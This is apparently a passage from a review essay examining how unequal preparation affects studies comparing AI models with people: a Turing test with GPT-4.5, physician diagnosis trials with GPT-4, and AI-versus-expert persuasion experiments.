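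The human witnesses read the rules of the game and one sentence about their role: "Your goal is to convince the Interrogator that you are a human." They got no tactical advice and didn't learn the results of their games until the end, though they could pick up ideas while playing the interrogator. Jones and Bergen excluded 23 people who had taken part in a similar experiment before. This was a sensible precaution for interrogators, but it also removed the witnesses most likely to know what interrogators look for, while the model's prompt drew on that kind of experience.

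The imbalance therefore favours the models. To measure its effect on the models' side, Jones and Bergen also tested them without the persona. GPT-4.5's win rate fell from 73% to 36% and LLaMa's from 56% to 38%. The shorter prompt still included the tactical advice, so the full effect of the prompt may be larger. The choice among prompts probably did not inflate the 73%, because Jones and Bergen chose the prompt in earlier games with other people, and GPT-4.5 then beat the human witnesses in both groups of participants.

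The researchers didn't test better instructions for the human witnesses. They call the question of whether the model or the people who wrote its prompt should get the credit "a distinction without a difference", because developers could train the same behaviour into a model. That is a fair answer about credit, but it doesn't address whether the human witnesses had comparable help.

Jones and Bergen also reply to the objection that the models won through superficial tricks of grammar and vocabulary. They argue that tricks alone can't be enough, because every game compares the model with a real person and the model has to seem more human than that person. This argument is weaker if the person doesn't know which tricks work. Interrogators most often explained their verdicts by the witness's style of writing (27%) or the flow of the conversation (23%). A person who writes carefully because the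 study is paid may lose to a model told to leave out apostrophes.

Useful advice for the human witnesses would have been easy to find. Verdicts that cited a witness's lack of knowledge were among the most accurate, so one tip could have been to be open about not knowing things. Jones and Bergen also suggest that the undergraduates may have judged better than the online workers because they could ask about slang or lunch spots on campus. A student who knew this could have mentioned a lunch spot without being asked.

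Only one witness can win each game, so human witnesses would need to raise their win rate by 23 percentage points to tie with GPT-4.5 and by 6 to tie with LLaMa. The persona raised GPT-4.5's win rate by 37 points and LLaMa's by 18. Advice would probably help people less, since they don't have to pretend to be human, but nobody has measured the gain.

The claim that GPT-4.5 seems more human than people is unsupported without that measurement. The comparison still supports the practical claim about whether ordinary people can spot a well-prompted model in a five-minute chat, because the preparation on both sides was realistic. Strangers who chat online have no coaching in how to seem human, and a scammer who used a model would tune its prompt.

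### GPT-4 and the physicians

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly assigned 50 physicians to work through written cases with either their usual resources, such as Google and medical reference services, or those resources plus GPT-4 through ChatGPT. Each physician had an hour for up to six cases. For each case, they gave three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, a final diagnosis and the next steps. Other physicians graded the answers without knowing who had produced them.

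The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The researchers also had GPT-4 answer the cases alone, and its median score was 92%.

The researchers wrote the prompt for GPT-4, revising it according to published advice on prompting, and gave the model no worked examples. The physicians who used GPT-4 wrote their own prompts and got no training. Of these 25 physicians, 16 used such chatbots less than once a month, including five who had never used one. The article doesn't say which cases the researchers used to develop their prompt. If they used the six test cases, the 92% may be somewhat too high.

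The imbalance favours GPT-4 working alone. Goh and colleagues didn't test how much it mattered, but they name prompt wording as a possible reason for the model's lead. They suggest training physicians in prompting or building ready-made prompts into hospital software. They also defend the lack of training as realistic, since many health systems provide chatbots with little or no instruction. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, points out that poor prompting by physicians remains a hypothesis because the trial didn't measure it.

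A trial by some of the same researchers comes closer to measuring it. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, wrote a standing prompt that made GPT-4 give its own analysis, compare it with the physician's, and point out where the two agreed and disagreed. A member of the team showed each group of physicians how to paste in a case and stayed available for questions. The case format and scoring scheme were the same as before.

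| | Goh and colleagues | Everett and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians with usual resources | 74% | 75% |
| Physicians with GPT-4 | 76% | 85% if GPT-4 answered first, 82% if the physician did |
| GPT-4 alone | 92% | 87% to 90% |

The first column gives medians and the second averages, so small differences between the columns mean little. The last cell is a range because the abstract and the results section give different figures. In the newer trial, physicians with GPT-4 scored within 2 to 8 points of the model alone, and the difference wasn't statistically significant.

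This result still doesn't measure the effect of training. The demonstration showed physicians how to paste in a case, not how to write a good prompt, and the larger change was that the researchers now supplied the prompt. The physicians were also more used to AI, with 33% and 42% of the two groups using it frequently, compared with 16% in the earlier trial. Isolating the effect of training would take a trial that gives all physicians the same chatbot and randomly assigns some of them to a course in prompting. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) reviews the recent trials and says only that benefits may be stronger when physicians get training in AI or a collaborative workflow.

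Training may also matter less for some tasks. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* reports a trial that tested 92 physicians on the decisions that come after a diagnosis. Those with GPT-4 scored higher than those with their usual resources alone.

The physicians without GPT-4 also had little preparation. They filled in a grid that the researchers had adapted for the trial, and the article mentions no practice case. GPT-4 alone beat them by 16 points (95% interval 2 to 30). In the wheelchair-access experiment described earlier, clear rules removed 43% of people's errors. If better preparation removed the same share of these physicians' errors, their score would rise by about 11 points and GPT-4's lead would shrink to about 5, well within the margin of error. Physicians know their subject better than online workers know building access, so preparation could help them less.

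The choice of physicians also affects the comparison. Nearly half of the physicians in the trial by Goh and colleagues were residents, who are still in training, and the median time in practice was three years. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of diagnostic performance comparison* (2025), which combined 83 studies, found generative AI about as accurate as non-expert physicians and 15.8 points less accurate than experts. Most of those studies had a high risk of bias and tested older models, so the figure is weak evidence of how models compare with experts today.

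The finding that physicians gained little from an unfamiliar chatbot still holds for how they used it at the time to diagnose written cases. The 95% interval for the gain is −4 to 8 points, which rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. Physicians in the newer trial nearly caught up with GPT-4 alone, so the earlier gap does not show that physicians with GPT-4 are much less able than GPT-4 alone. Whether GPT-4 diagnosed better than well-prepared physicians remains open.

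### AI against expert persuaders

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) made an unusual effort to prepare the human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In their first three experiments, British participants rated their agreement with a policy stance from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI model, and rated it again. The researchers measured persuasion as the shift in opinion relative to the shift among people who had chatted with an AI about something non-political.

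| Persuaders | Number | Preparation | Shift in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers | 132 | None | 4.7 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 4 days' notice, 3 hours of practice | 7.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 7 days' notice | 6.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 21 days' notice, 8 hours of paid research, 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 |
| Returning debaters after coaching | 43 | About 6 weeks' notice, 16 hours of paid preparation, 7 hours of practice, feedback | 9.7 |
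| AI models | 6 | A prompt based on earlier research | 13 to 14 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the policy stances that everyone argued for, and the most persuasive of them could win £1,000. Measured in hours and money, the people got far more preparation than the models did.

The models' preparation had mostly happened earlier. Their prompt told them to rely on providing information, the strategy that Hackenburg and other colleagues had found most effective in a 2025 study. The human persuaders chose their own strategies, and in the first experiment nobody told them how persuasive they had been. The models therefore started with better information about what works, and a reader who counted only hours would miss this difference.

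Hackenburg and colleagues tested this difference. For the second experiment, 43 of the debaters came back for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could read the AI's prompt, chat with the AI, and see how far each of their earlier conversations had shifted the other person's opinion. They could also see what the AI would have written at any point in those conversations. Afterwards they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more factual claims per conversation.

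Coaching made the debaters only 1.0 to 1.4 points more persuasive, depending on the calculation, and the 95% interval for the lower estimate runs from −0.5 to 2.5. The AI still led the coached debaters by 4.1 points, so even a further gain of 2.5 points would not close the gap. Not knowing the strategy also doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle for people. In 71% of the human conversations, the persuader reported relying more on stories, shared values or listening than on facts, and those conversations were about as persuasive as the rest.

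The amount of text explains the AI's lead better. The debaters' messages averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while the AI sent 294 words in under a second. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' speed and message length, it tied with the coached debaters (difference 0.0 points, interval −1.7 to 1.6). This test is an example of Firestone's rule of putting human limits on the machine. The restricted AI kept its strategy of providing information, and a prompt developed for short messages might have done better, so the tie doesn't prove the two sides are equally good at choosing their words.

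The debaters may have lost part of the benefit of their preparation because the researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep out text written by AI. A debater with eight hours of research notes couldn't paste in a prepared paragraph, and people couldn't type while they waited for a reply. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that this may have slowed people down. Debaters might close part of the gap if they could paste their own notes, but nobody has tested that.

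The preparation was less balanced in the fourth experiment, on donations to Save the Children. Participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity. They could then donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. The researchers had picked the model that did best in the earlier experiments, and its prompt used a strategy that had worked in a previous study of real-world action. The canvassers had seven days' notice but no paid preparation, practice on the platform or coaching.

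The canvassers would have to more than triple their effect to close that gap. Coaching raised the debaters' effect by less than a fifth, so the AI would probably still lead, though the size of its lead could change. Getting people to donate a few pence after a text chat is also very different from these canvassers' usual work.

The claim that AI out-persuades experts in text conversations between strangers still holds, at least for the immediate effect and the chat conditions in the study. The advantage was much smaller when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, after five to ten months. The AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 points and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, and the effect on donations had disappeared for both. Their conclusion that training people "does not appear to close that gap" holds for eight hours of coaching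 on this platform, but they tried only one coaching programme and didn't revise it after seeing the results.
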